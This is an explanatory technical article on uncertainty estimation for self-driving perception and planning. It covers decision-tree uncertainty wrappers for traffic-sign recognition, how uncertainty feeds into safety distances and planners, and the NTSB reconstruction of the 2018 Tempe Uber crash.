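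In the sign studies, the network is a classifier that receives an image of a single sign and outputs a class such as "speed limit 50". The wrapper estimates the probability that this class is wrong. The estimate doesn't cover signs the detector missed, billboards it mistook for signs, or correctly read signs that apply to another lane.

### Sorting images by how hard they are to read

Engineers first list quality factors, which are conditions that make signs harder to read, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. The car must be able to measure each one while driving. For example, it could measure rain with a rain sensor or with a second network trained to recognise rain in the image.

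A decision tree then groups images with similar error rates. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the factors, and an algorithm learns the questions from images for which engineers know whether the classifier was right. It tries many questions, keeps the one that best separates wrong outputs from correct ones, and repeats the search within each of the two groups. The first question might be whether rain exceeds 2 mm per hour, and the next, only for images with less rain, whether it is dark. All images in the same final group, called a leaf, get the same uncertainty.

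The error rates from this first step are unreliable because the algorithm chose questions that happened to suit the training images. The engineers keep the questions but count the errors again on a separate calibration set. That set's mix of weather and light has to match what the car will encounter, since a leaf's error rate also depends on conditions the questions don't cover.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) illustrates the result with a network that reports a 50 sign with 0.9999 confidence. For coordinates in Mannheim, the wrapper gives an uncertainty below 0.3% in dry weather and 2.1% with about 7 mm of rain per hour. For coordinates in New York, outside the area for which the engineers built the system, it gives 100%. *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* (Kläs and Jöckel) shows the same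 three cases but gives 0.2% and 1.7% for Mannheim, so the numbers are probably illustrative, not measured. Even so, 0.3% is thirty times the 0.01% that a reader might infer from the confidence score.

### How many error-free images a low estimate needs

Even if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration images in a leaf, its true error rate there may be above zero. The wrapper therefore reports an upper bound, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the number of mistakes observed.

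Suppose the true error rate is p and the leaf contains n independent images. The probability that the classifier gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a bound at 95% confidence, p has to be just large enough for an error-free result to have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 error-free images, the bound is about 0.1%. The engineers would need 300,000 error-free images in that one leaf to lower it to 0.001%.

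A higher confidence level only changes the constant in the numerator.

| Confidence level | Bound without errors | With 200 images | With 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.0/n | 1.5% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 4.6/n | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| 99.9% | 6.9/n | 3.4% | 0.23% |
| 99.99% | 9.2/n | 4.5% | 0.31% |

Each observed error raises the upper bound on the error rate. At 95% confidence, the bound for 3,000 images is 0.10% with no errors and 0.16% with one. For 1,000 images with 20 errors, an observed rate of 2%, the bound is about 2.9%.

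The higher confidence levels in the table matter because a tree has many leaves. A tree eight questions deep can have up to 256, and at 95% confidence about 13 of their bounds could be too low by chance. At 99.9%, the expected number is about 0.25, but each leaf needs more than twice as many images for the same bound. The need for images also limits how finely the engineers can divide the conditions, because every extra question splits the calibration images into smaller groups with looser bounds.

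### Checking that the car is within scope

The error rates are valid only under the conditions that the calibration data represent. A second part of the wrapper therefore estimates the probability that the car is outside its intended scope, for instance by comparing its GPS position with the borders of Germany.

The combination of the two parts follows from elementary probability. Let s be the probability that the car is out of scope and q the bound from the tree. If the wrapper assumes that every output out of scope is wrong, the total uncertainty is

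u = s + (1 − s) · q = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q).

With s = 0.01 and q = 0.02, u is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298. When the car is certainly out of scope, u is 1, as in the New York example. Because u is never smaller than s, establishing a bound of 0.1% is pointless if the scope check leaves a 1% doubt.

Checking that a car is inside Germany is simple, but it can't detect signs of a new design or an ageing camera lens that produces images unlike those in the calibration set. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) describes SafeML, a statistical check that collects recent inputs in a buffer and compares their distribution with that of the training data. For example, if 10% of the training images were darker than a certain level but 60% of the recent ones are, the two brightness distributions differ by 0.5 at that level. One common measure of distance is the largest such difference. If the distance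 exceeds a set threshold, the system takes another action, such as calling an operator. The original method gave no guidance on how many samples to collect or where to set the threshold, but a later framework supplied both.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes a further version that adds a metric for the uncertainty that comes from the context, and demonstrates it on German traffic signs and on person detection. Having to fill a buffer is the weak point for a monitor that must judge one sign at a time. If the software compares sign images, collecting a hundred of them may take an hour of driving, and the check is of little use for the first unfamiliar sign.

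### Three simple rules for a sequence of images

The wrapper produces one estimate per image, but a monitor needs one for the whole sequence of images showing a sign. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared three simple rules for combining these estimates.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined uncertainty |
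|---|---|---|
| Naive (product) | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Opportune (minimum) | smallest of the three | 0.05 |
| Worst-case (maximum) | largest of the three | 0.2 |

The results differ by a factor of 200. With a threshold of 0.01, a monitor would accept the reading under the product rule and reject it under the other two.

The product is the probability that all three readings are wrong if the errors are independent, but on the road they rarely are. Suppose 2% of signs carry mud that makes the classifier misread them in every image. The probability of three wrong readings is then at least 0.02, which is 20 times the product. A fourth image would not bring the probability below 0.02, but it would make the product even smaller. In the experiment by Groß and colleagues, the classifier misread 7.89% of single images. Ten independent errors at that rate would have a probability of about one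 in 100 billion, but a majority vote over ten images was wrong for 3.69% of the sequences.

Taking the minimum of the estimates doesn't require them to be independent. The minimum is valid if none of the estimates is too low, but this is hard to guarantee because each one is a bound that holds only with a certain confidence. If each of ten estimates independently had a 1% chance of being too low, there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one was, and that estimate would be more likely than the others to be the smallest and so to be chosen.

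The maximum avoids this problem but makes poor use of the clearer images captured as the car approaches the sign. The first image often shows a small, distant sign and may have an uncertainty of 0.2. The combined value then stays at 0.2 or higher, even when the car is close enough to read the sign clearly. A monitor that uses the maximum will therefore reject many correct readings.

All three rules also ignore whether the readings agree. If the classifier reads 50, 50 and 60 in the three images, at least one reading is wrong, but the combined uncertainties are the same as for 50, 50 and 50.

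### A wrapper for sequences

Groß and colleagues therefore built a second decision tree that receives information about the whole sequence. The software stores the readings and their uncertainties in a buffer and empties it when the tracker moves on to another sign. After each image, a majority vote over the buffer determines the class, with the latest reading breaking a tie. The second tree then estimates the probability that the vote is wrong. In addition to the quality factors for the current image, it uses four features of the sequence:

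- the share of readings that agree with the vote
- the number of images so far
- the number of different classes among the readings
- the cumulative certainty, which adds up 1 − u for every reading that agrees with the vote and counts the others as zero

For the readings 50, 50 and 60 with uncertainties 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, the vote is 50. The share is 2/3, the number of images 3, the number of classes 2, and the cumulative certainty 0.9 + 0.95 + 0 = 1.85. If the third reading had also been 50, the share would be 1, the number of classes 1 and the cumulative certainty 2.65, so the tree can separate the two cases. The second tree also requires no assumption that errors are independent, because its leaves contain the error rates of the vote itself, counted on calibration sequences that include any correlation between errors.

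Groß and colleagues used the training part of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains 1,307 sequences of 29 or 30 images. Each sequence shows one sign as a car approaches it. They split the sequences at random into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. The benchmark does not record the weather, so they added nine defects to the images by computer: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur.

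The researchers added each defect to the training images at low, medium and high strength, which produced 409,440 images. For calibration and testing, they wanted the defects to occur about as often as on German roads, so they combined historical data from the German weather service with street locations from OpenStreetMap into 2.7 million situations. They randomly assigned 28 different situations to each sequence, which produced 329,280 images each for calibration and testing. From every sequence they took ten consecutive images with a random starting point, to include both near and distant signs. The trees were at most eight questions deep, each leaf had to contain at least 200 calibration images, and the bounds had a confidence level of 99.9%.

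The majority vote reduced the error rate from 7.89% for single images to 5.57%, averaged over all ten steps. It made no difference in the first two steps, because it resolves a conflict between two readings by choosing the latest one. It helped from the third step on, and the error rate was still falling at the tenth.

The researchers compared the uncertainty estimates using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct reading). Lower scores are better. The last column gives the part of the score that comes from estimates below the observed error rate, which are the dangerous ones for a monitor.

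| Class from | Uncertainty from | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Majority vote | Original wrapper, current image only | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Majority vote | Product | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Majority vote | Minimum | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Majority vote | Maximum | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Majority vote | Wrapper for sequences | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

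The product rule has a slightly better Brier score than the original wrapper but is more than a hundred times as overconfident, so the Brier score alone is a poor basis for choosing a rule. The maximum rule has almost no overconfidence. The wrapper for sequences does best on both measures.

As a baseline for these scores, an estimator that always gave the overall error rate of 5.57%, regardless of the weather, would score 0.0557 × 0.9443 = 0.0526 for the majority vote. The maximum rule does worse. For single images, the same calculation gives 0.0727, and the original wrapper's 0.0661 is only about 9% lower. Information about rain, darkness and dirt therefore helped rather little in predicting which individual images the classifier would misread. The wrapper for sequences improves on the constant estimate by 32%.

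Most of that improvement comes from one feature, the share of agreeing readings. The score is 0.0498 without any sequence features, 0.0370 with only this share, and 0.0356 with all four features. Combining the share with just the cumulative certainty also gives 0.0356. So although the wrapper sits outside the classifier, its most useful evidence is how consistent the classifier's outputs are. But the share is 1 whether the classifier reads a sign correctly in all ten images or misreads a muddy 50 sign as 60 in all ten.

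### What the lowest estimate means for a monitor

The wrapper for sequences gave its lowest uncertainty estimate, 0.72%, for 65.9% of the readings in the test. That estimate was less than half the original wrapper's lowest, and it applied to nearly twice the share of readings.

A monitor could accept only these readings. Out of 10,000, the majority vote gets about 9,443 right and 557 wrong. The monitor would accept 6,590, of which at most about 47 are wrong if the bound holds. It would therefore accept roughly 69% of the correct readings, and reject about 2,900 correct ones along with at least 510 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted readings would be about an eighth of the original. Whether this reduction is enough depends on the fallback, because the car would have to do without a reading about a third of the time. These figures average over all ten steps, and a monitor that waited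 for the later images would probably do better.

The stated confidence of 99.9% is harder to accept. At that level, a bound of 0.72% requires at least 960 independent images without an error. The calibration set has about 110,000 images after the selection of ten per sequence, but they show only 392 signs, each under 28 simulated conditions. Ten consecutive images of one sign in the same rain are far from independent, which is why Groß and colleagues found the product rule unsuitable. If each sign counted as one sample, 392 signs without an error would support a bound of only 1.8%. The simulated conditions add some information, so the effective number of independent samples lies somewhere between 392 and 110,000, but the size of the leaf doesn't determine it. The test is somewhat reassuring because it used different signs and found no overconfidence, but it also covered only 392 signs, from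 the same benchmark and with the same simulated defects.

### Jumps at the boundaries of the tree

A decision tree can give very different uncertainty estimates for nearly identical situations. Gerber and colleagues show a tree for pedestrian detection in which the uncertainty is 0.06 for pedestrians up to 11.45 metres away and 0.21 for those a little farther off. When a pedestrian steps back from 11.4 to 11.5 metres, the estimate more than triples, though the image has hardly changed. Both figures are valid as averages over whole groups, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would accept the detection at 11.4 metres and reject it at 11.5. A noisy distance measurement near the boundary could make the monitor switch back and forth from one image to the next.

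Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth the jumps. A random forest averages many trees whose boundaries differ slightly. Fuzzy and soft trees send each case down both branches with different weights, so a pedestrian close to a boundary gets a mixture of the two estimates. The other two methods were ensembles of fuzzy trees and ensembles of soft trees. The data came from CARLA, a driving simulator, with more than 1.2 million data points for training and about 400,000 each for calibration and evaluation. The researchers used an off-the-shelf YOLOv3 network as the detector and counted a detection as correct if its IoU was at least 0.25.

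| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.119 |
| Single decision tree | 0.122 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 |
| Ensemble of soft trees | 0.163 |

All five methods produced smoother estimates, but only the random forest also scored slightly better than the single tree. Gerber and colleagues still consider the forest less attractive in many cases, because half of its score came from overconfidence, compared with almost none of the single tree's. That comparison may be unfair to the forest. The overconfidence calculation groups cases with the same estimate and compares that estimate with the group's error rate. A single tree produces few distinct estimates, so its groups are large, but a forest or a soft tree can give nearly every case its own estimate. A group with one case has an error rate of either 0 or 1, so even a good estimate looks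 badly wrong. The soft trees' results fit this explanation, since practically their whole score counts as unreliability.

A better argument for the single tree is that each of its estimates is a bound for a specific group of calibration images, and an engineer can inspect that group and count the errors. The average over a hundred trees does not correspond to any such group, so the simple derivation of the bound does not apply to it.

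The experiment also gave the wrapper each pedestrian's true distance and how much of the body was hidden, which the simulator recorded but a car might not have. A real car would have no distance to put into the tree for a pedestrian that the detector missed.

### Comparison with deep ensembles

In 2021 Jöckel and Kläs compared the wrapper with deep ensembles. According to a summary by Gerber and colleagues, the pair tested both methods under unfavourable conditions, such as limited training data, and concluded that the wrapper is especially useful in such conditions. Its other advantages were interpretable estimates and statistical bounds, which an ensemble lacks. Kläs helped invent the wrapper, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

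The conclusion about limited data is plausible, because ensemble members that learned from the same few images of rain may agree on the same wrong reading of a wet sign. The wrapper gives a high uncertainty estimate as long as the calibration set shows that the classifier often fails in rain. But the wrapper responds only to the factors on its list, while an ensemble responds to the image itself. If a sticker covers part of the number on a dry, sunny day, the ensemble members may disagree, while a wrapper without a factor for stickers treats the image like any other in good weather.

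Engineers can use both, because the tree accepts any numerical value as a factor, including an ensemble's disagreement. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023) considers a similar combination with conformal prediction.

### Simulated defects and factors chosen by hand

Groß and colleagues expect their results to carry over to natural images, since their simulated defects are highly realistic and other researchers have found similar-sized improvements. The second reason supports the majority vote more than the uncertainty estimates. A simulation provides the exact strength of every defect, which a car would have to measure. Windscreen rain sensors are standard equipment, but it is much harder to determine how dirty a sign is without first being able to read it. Errors in these measurements would put images into the wrong leaf.

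The simulation also determined how strongly the errors in a sequence depend on each other. Rain, haze and dirt stayed constant through all the images of a sign, and only motion blur and artificial backlight could change. On a real road, the view can also change between images when a wiper briefly clears it or a lorry throws up spray. If real defects come and go more quickly than the simulated ones, a majority vote could make fewer errors than in the experiment, and the error rates in the leaves would then be too high. They would be too low if the real causes of error last longer.

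The wrapper cannot distinguish errors caused by unlisted conditions from correct readings in the same leaf. Suppose the leaf for dry, bright weather contains 10,000 readings, ten of them wrong because of faded paint or an overhanging branch. An estimate slightly above 0.1% is correct for the leaf as a whole, but every reading in the leaf gets that estimate, so no threshold can separate the ten wrong ones from the rest. It is probably also the lowest estimate the wrapper ever gives. The better the classifier copes with the listed conditions, the larger the share of its remaining errors that unlisted conditions cause.

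*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) later reported a similar result outside driving. It applied wrappers to small networks that recognise cell types in blood samples from 100 donors. The wrappers used factors such as how closely a cell's measurements resemble those of its neighbours, instead of rain and darkness. These factors improved on the basic measurements for natural killer cells, where the network was only moderately accurate, but not for B cells and T cells, where it was already very accurate.

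In the same study, the Brier score for lymphocytes fell from 0.00311 to 0.00286 when the tree also received the class that the network had chosen. In a car, the network would already provide this input. A reading of 60 may well be wrong more often than a reading of "stop", because 60 resembles 50 and 80, while no other sign has the shape of a stop sign.

There is little evidence from production vehicles. *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes Fraunhofer IESE's work with IAV, a German automotive engineering company, to apply the wrapper to one of IAV's existing AI components, but gives no error rates. The part of the wrapper that checks whether inputs are within the intended scope has had even less testing. Groß and colleagues left it out because all their images came from within that scope, and Jöckel and colleagues also left it out for their blood samples.

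## How uncertainty changes what the vehicle does

After an ensemble or a wrapper attaches an uncertainty to an output, the software still needs a rule for changing the vehicle's speed, distance or path in response. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht treat uncertainty as a fault detector, like those in safety-critical hardware. Engineers first list the faults that matter, such as a car mistaken for a pedestrian or a heading that is off by up to 5 degrees. They then measure how many of these faults the uncertainty detects and design a reaction, which Aravantinos and Schlicht regard as a job for the system's architects, separate from machine learning. They also argue that a fault is either present or absent, so a continuous uncertainty is useful only for deciding whether there is one.

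A monitor with a single threshold fits that view. But a car can also react by degrees, for instance by leaving slightly more room when it is slightly less certain, and then the continuous uncertainty value matters.

### Four designs for a doubtful value

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) compares both kinds of reaction. Its example is a platoon, in which one vehicle follows another closely. The follower's software estimates the road friction under the leader, because a leader with good grip can stop in a short distance and the follower then needs a larger gap. Only an underestimate is dangerous here, so the uncertainty u of a friction value is the probability that the true friction is higher.

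The designs differ in what they receive and in whether the acceptable uncertainty is fixed.

- An uncertainty supervisor receives one friction value and its u. If u exceeds a fixed threshold, the supervisor replaces the value with the highest friction the leader could have.
- An adaptive uncertainty supervisor does the same with a threshold that varies with the situation. At low speed, for example, a rear-end collision does less harm, so the threshold can be looser.
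- A safety margin selector receives u for every possible friction value and chooses the lowest value that keeps u within a fixed limit.
- An adaptive safety margin selector also works from the full distribution, but with a limit that varies with the situation.

If the limit varies by situation, engineers could abuse this by dividing driving into ever narrower situations until each looks harmless. Groß and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, forbids lowering the required level of rigour in this way.

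On a wet road, the network might estimate a friction of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.033. The software adds a fixed margin of 0.15 and gives the supervisor 0.79. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true friction is higher than 0.79 about three times in a million. The supervisor accepts the value if its threshold is one in 100,000. If the threshold is one in a million, it rejects the value and the follower has to assume 1.1, which is more grip than dry asphalt usually offers. A margin selector with the same two thresholds would choose friction values of 0.78 and 0.80, respectively.

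### The platooning simulation

The follower's minimum distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules published in 2017. If both vehicles travel at speed v, it is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b_F) − v² / (2b_L).

Here ρ is the follower's reaction time, a is its possible acceleration during that time, b_F is the deceleration it can reliably achieve, and b_L is the leader's maximum deceleration. If tyre grip, rather than the brakes, limits the leader's deceleration, b_L is the friction coefficient multiplied by 9.81 m/s².

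At 70 km/h, v is 19.4 m/s. With ρ = 0.1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_F = 6.4 m/s², which roughly reproduces the published averages, the follower needs 1.9 + 0.01 + 30.2 = 32.1 metres to stop. A leader with a friction coefficient of 1.1 stops in 17.5 metres, so the gap must be 14.6 metres. If the follower could safely assume a coefficient of 0.8, the leader would need 24.1 metres to stop and a gap of 8.0 metres would be enough.

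Groß and colleagues averaged this distance over speeds of 60 to 80 km/h and four kinds of weather, for a fast automatic reaction and one as slow as a human's.

| Design | Mean friction assumed | Mean distance, 0.1 s reaction | Mean distance, 0.8 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 1.10 | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| One uncertainty for all situations | 1.06 | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 1.01 | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
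| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 1.00 | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 0.92 | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 0.91 | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best design saves 4.3 metres at either reaction time, which is 29% of the shorter distance but only 13% of the longer one. Using the full distribution saves about 2 metres compared with a supervisor, while varying the limit saves only about 0.3 metres. The wet-road example explains the difference. At 70 km/h, a rejection adds almost 7 metres to the follower's gap, whereas a margin selector under the stricter limit adds about 0.6 metres. A yes-or-no answer therefore adds a lot of distance whenever the default is far from the likely value.

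The simulation assumed an acceptable uncertainty of one in 100,000 while a driver supervises and one in a million otherwise, and that each case makes up half of the driving time. It also assumed how often each kind of weather occurs, but the stated frequencies of 300, 100, 60 and 5 days a year add up to 465 days. Most importantly, no network estimated friction. The researchers assumed normally distributed errors with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.075 and calculated u from the same distributions, so the uncertainty was correct by construction.

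An error in the standard deviation matters a great deal at such small probabilities. A limit of one in a million puts the chosen friction value 4.75 standard deviations above the estimate. If the true standard deviation on the wet road were 0.044 instead of 0.033, the friction would exceed that value about 180 times in a million. A separate problem is whether data can establish such small probabilities at all. The method can also fail to help when the standard deviation is accurate but large. With an estimated friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, none of the designs improved on the worst case.

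### A safety margin with a real detector

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a similar idea with neural networks that process images. In the CARLA simulator, a car followed another along a lane, using YOLOv8n to detect the car ahead and LaneNet to find the lane. They collected about 5,000 pairs of perceived and true positions in varied weather, and trained a second network to output a set of possible true positions for each perceived one. The controller acts on the riskiest position in the set. If the detector puts the car ahead at 30 metres but the set extends from 24 to 33 metres, the controller brakes as if the distance were 24.

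The test had 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car completed all of them safely with perfect perception, but with the two networks it hit the other car or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain. Acting on the riskiest position made 33 of those 45 safe and added only 2.8% to the driving time on average.

In the other 12, the true position lay outside the set at some point. The method is provably safe if the set always contains the true position, but on test data the set contained it only 91.2% of the time.

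How well the correction worked also depended on the steering controller. With the same detector and the same method for building the sets, the correction rescued 15 of 15 scenarios for one controller, 12 of 15 for another and only 6 of 15 for the third. A test of the uncertainty estimate on recorded images could not have shown this dependence.

### A speed limit has no safe default

Only an underestimate of the leader's friction is dangerous, so the worst case is obvious. A speed limit has no such obvious worst case, because a value that is too high leads to speeding and one that is too low can cause a rear-end collision. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and its network reads a sign as 70 with an uncertainty above the threshold, an uncertainty supervisor would replace the 70 with a default value, but any default would be dangerous in some situations.

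| Default | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Lowest limit in use, 30 km/h | On a motorway, where traffic at 120 km/h approaches from behind at 25 metres per second |
| Last accepted limit | Wherever the limit has just dropped |
| Limit stored in the map | At new roadworks and on roads with outdated map data |
| General limit for this type of road | At every local restriction, such as a sharp bend or a school |

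Many signs stand where the speed limit changes, so if the car keeps the last accepted limit, that limit is likely to be wrong when the car needs a new one.

A margin selector can react more gradually. Suppose the software assigns probabilities of 1% to a speed limit of 30, 4% to 50, 90% to 70 and 5% to 100. If the car is allowed a 5% probability that the true limit is below its chosen speed, it can drive at 70. If it is allowed only 1%, it must choose 50, and at 0.1% it must choose 30. This controls the risk of speeding but not the risk of driving too slowly. At 50, there is a 95% probability that the true limit is higher. The designer would need to set a maximum probability for that error too, and on a busy motorway there may be no speed that satisfies both requirements.

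The acceptable uncertainty for signs can hardly be as low as in the platoon, because a threshold of one in 100,000 would reject every reading from the wrapper for sequences. A higher threshold is defensible because a misread sign rarely causes a crash directly. But even with the threshold set at the wrapper's lowest estimate, the default would replace about a third of the readings.

### Passing uncertainty on to the planner

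A car has to handle many uncertain values. If the acceptable risk is one in a million and five values contribute to it, the designer can allow each value a risk of one in five million. Groß and colleagues note that this wastes some of the allowed risk, because one value may exceed its share while the others need almost none of theirs. They propose combining all the uncertainties first and applying the limit to the result.

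*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that has to cross an intersection while another vehicle approaches. The software runs one tracking filter for each manoeuvre the other driver might make (straight on, left or right). It compares each filter's predictions with the measured positions to update the probability of each manoeuvre. It also predicts a path for each manoeuvre, with a covariance that describes how far the other vehicle may be from each predicted point.

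The probability of a collision is 1 − Φ(d/σ), where d is the predicted gap at the closest point, σ is the combined standard deviation of both positions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the predicted gap is 1.2 metres and the standard deviations are 0.3 metres for the car's own position and 0.4 metres for the other vehicle's, the combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres and the collision probability is 0.8%. This is below the threshold of 1%, so the car proceeds. If the predicted gap stays the same but the other vehicle's standard deviation rises to 0.6 metres, the combined value is 0.67 metres and the probability is 3.7%, so the car yields.

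To yield, the software marks off a rectangle of the lane that ends before the other vehicle's predicted path, and the planner looks for a trajectory inside it. Xu and colleagues compared this planner with two others over 100 simulated crossings.

| Planner | Collisions | Reached the far side | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty, assumes constant velocity | 36% | 64% | 7.7 s |
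| Builds the probability limit into the trajectory calculation | 10% | 58% | 11.9 s |
| Marks off a safe rectangle first | 0% | 100% | 11.9 s |

The planner with a 36% collision rate is a weak baseline because it could not predict turns, and almost all its collisions involved a left turn. The planner with a 10% collision rate received the same predictions as the best planner, but growing uncertainty required more clearance than the lane offered. As a result, the calculation had no solution in 14% of cycles, and the car repeated its last command. How a planner uses uncertainty can therefore matter as much as the uncertainty itself. The best planner had no collisions in 100 trials, which is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%, and its crossings took almost twice as long as on an empty road.

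Xu and colleagues also removed one source of information at a time. The collision rate rose to 29% with random manoeuvre probabilities, to 9% with straight-line predictions, and to 5% when the software received near-perfect positions and therefore calculated a smaller covariance. They take the 5% as evidence that the position uncertainty is necessary. But if the positions were near-perfect, the smaller covariance was correct. The larger one may have given the car clearance it needed for another reason, such as braking.

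The simulation added normally distributed noise to true positions, and a motion capture system tracked the small robots in a later test, so neither used a neural detector.

A feature that is harder to defend is that the software calculates a collision probability for every manoeuvre but acts only on the one for the most likely manoeuvre. If the other vehicle has an 80% chance of going straight on, which poses no danger, and a 20% chance of turning left, which would almost certainly cause a collision, the car may proceed. The researchers respond that the covariance grows when the software cannot tell the manoeuvres apart, but this helps less at 80 to 20 than when the probabilities are nearly equal.

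A planner can instead prepare for several possible outcomes. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts reactive planners, which switch to a fallback after identifying a hazard, with proactive ones. A proactive planner calculates a shared first stretch of trajectory from which the car can still either proceed or stop, and postpones the choice until the other driver's intention is clear. In the example, the car would approach slowly enough to stop if the other vehicle turned. The paper mentions a probability of 0.95 as a possible threshold for treating the intention as settled, but adds that reacting to such a threshold depends on how well the estimate is calibrated. If manoeuvres with a stated probability of 0.95 occur only 80% of the time, the planner gives up its alternatives too early in one case out of five.

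### Comparing the risk of different actions

Another group of methods estimates the danger of each possible action. Groß and colleagues describe Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment (SINADRA), which Reich and Trapp proposed in 2020. It uses a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, to estimate how likely each action is to end in an accident. The network can account for perception uncertainty as well as the behaviour of other people.

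Suppose a detection at the kerb has a 0.6 probability of being a real pedestrian, and a pedestrian there has a 0.05 probability of stepping out. If one does, the car has a 0.4 probability of failing to stop in time at its current speed and a 0.02 probability if it slows down. The risk is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.2% at the current speed and 0.06% at the lower one. A monitor with an uncertainty threshold of 0.3 would have rejected this detection, but including it in the risk calculation gives the car a reason to slow down.

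PURSS, a 2020 proposal by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, extends the RSS rules to uncertain perception by replacing the single description of the surroundings with a set of possible ones. Groß and colleagues object that the proposal includes no architecture for implementing it and no study of its effect on driving. That effect could be considerable, since planners that avoid every possible future, however unlikely, can leave the car unable to move, according to Xu and colleagues.

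### Reacting only when it would change the plan

Much uncertainty does not affect what the car should do. For example, the car can remain uncertain about an object on the far side of a barrier without needing a fallback. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how much the plan would improve if the uncertainty disappeared.

SIGMA lets a car send an image to a larger model in the cloud, which takes time and costs money. The onboard software first plans a cautious trajectory around obstacles enlarged to allow for position errors. It then draws several plausible sets of obstacle positions from the estimated uncertainty and plans a trajectory for each. Every trajectory gets a penalty for deviating from the route and for abrupt control. If the cautious plan has a penalty of 100 and four samples have penalties of 100, 98, 70 and 60, the expected gain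 from knowing the exact positions is (0 + 2 + 30 + 40) / 4 = 18%. If all four penalties were between 98 and 100, knowing the positions would hardly help. The car contacts the cloud only if the gain outweighs the cost of the request and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

Chen and colleagues compared SIGMA in the CARLA simulator with a car that contacted the cloud at fixed intervals. On a route with two groups of unfamiliar objects, SIGMA made two requests instead of four and finished in 22.4 seconds instead of 24.1. At a crossroads with a slow, unfamiliar vehicle ahead, SIGMA made a request at the right moment to overtake and finished in 17.3 seconds, 26.2% faster than the fixed-interval car. But in another test at lower speed, the fixed-interval car was slightly faster when there were zero or one unfamiliar objects, and SIGMA was faster when there were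 two.

The saving in requests is plausible, but the expected gain is a poor way to detect dangerous mistakes. SIGMA compares a cautious plan with less cautious alternatives, so it mainly finds cases where the car is too careful. If the detector places a cyclist a metre too far to the side with very small uncertainty, all the samples lie close to the wrong position. The plans then hardly differ, the expected gain is near zero, and the car does not request help. Filtering uncertainty by relevance reduces needless reactions, but it cannot detect an error that the uncertainty estimate has missed.

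### Changing classifications in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and later as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It then treated her as stationary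 or, after a few consistent detections, as moving along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Even then the car did not brake immediately, because its designers had been concerned about false alarms. The software suppressed emergency manoeuvres for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act. The car began to slow down 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

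The repeated changes of class showed that the classification was uncertain, but the software treated each new class as certain. It also discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her class changed, although the position data were more reliable than the class. Together, those positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane, however she was classified. The tracking filters of Xu and colleagues would keep the positions while updating the probabilities of different explanations. After the crash, Uber changed its software to retain an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay.

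When too many alarms are false, designers have reason to make the car wait before it reacts, which also delays its response to true alarms.

### Models that go straight from cameras to a trajectory

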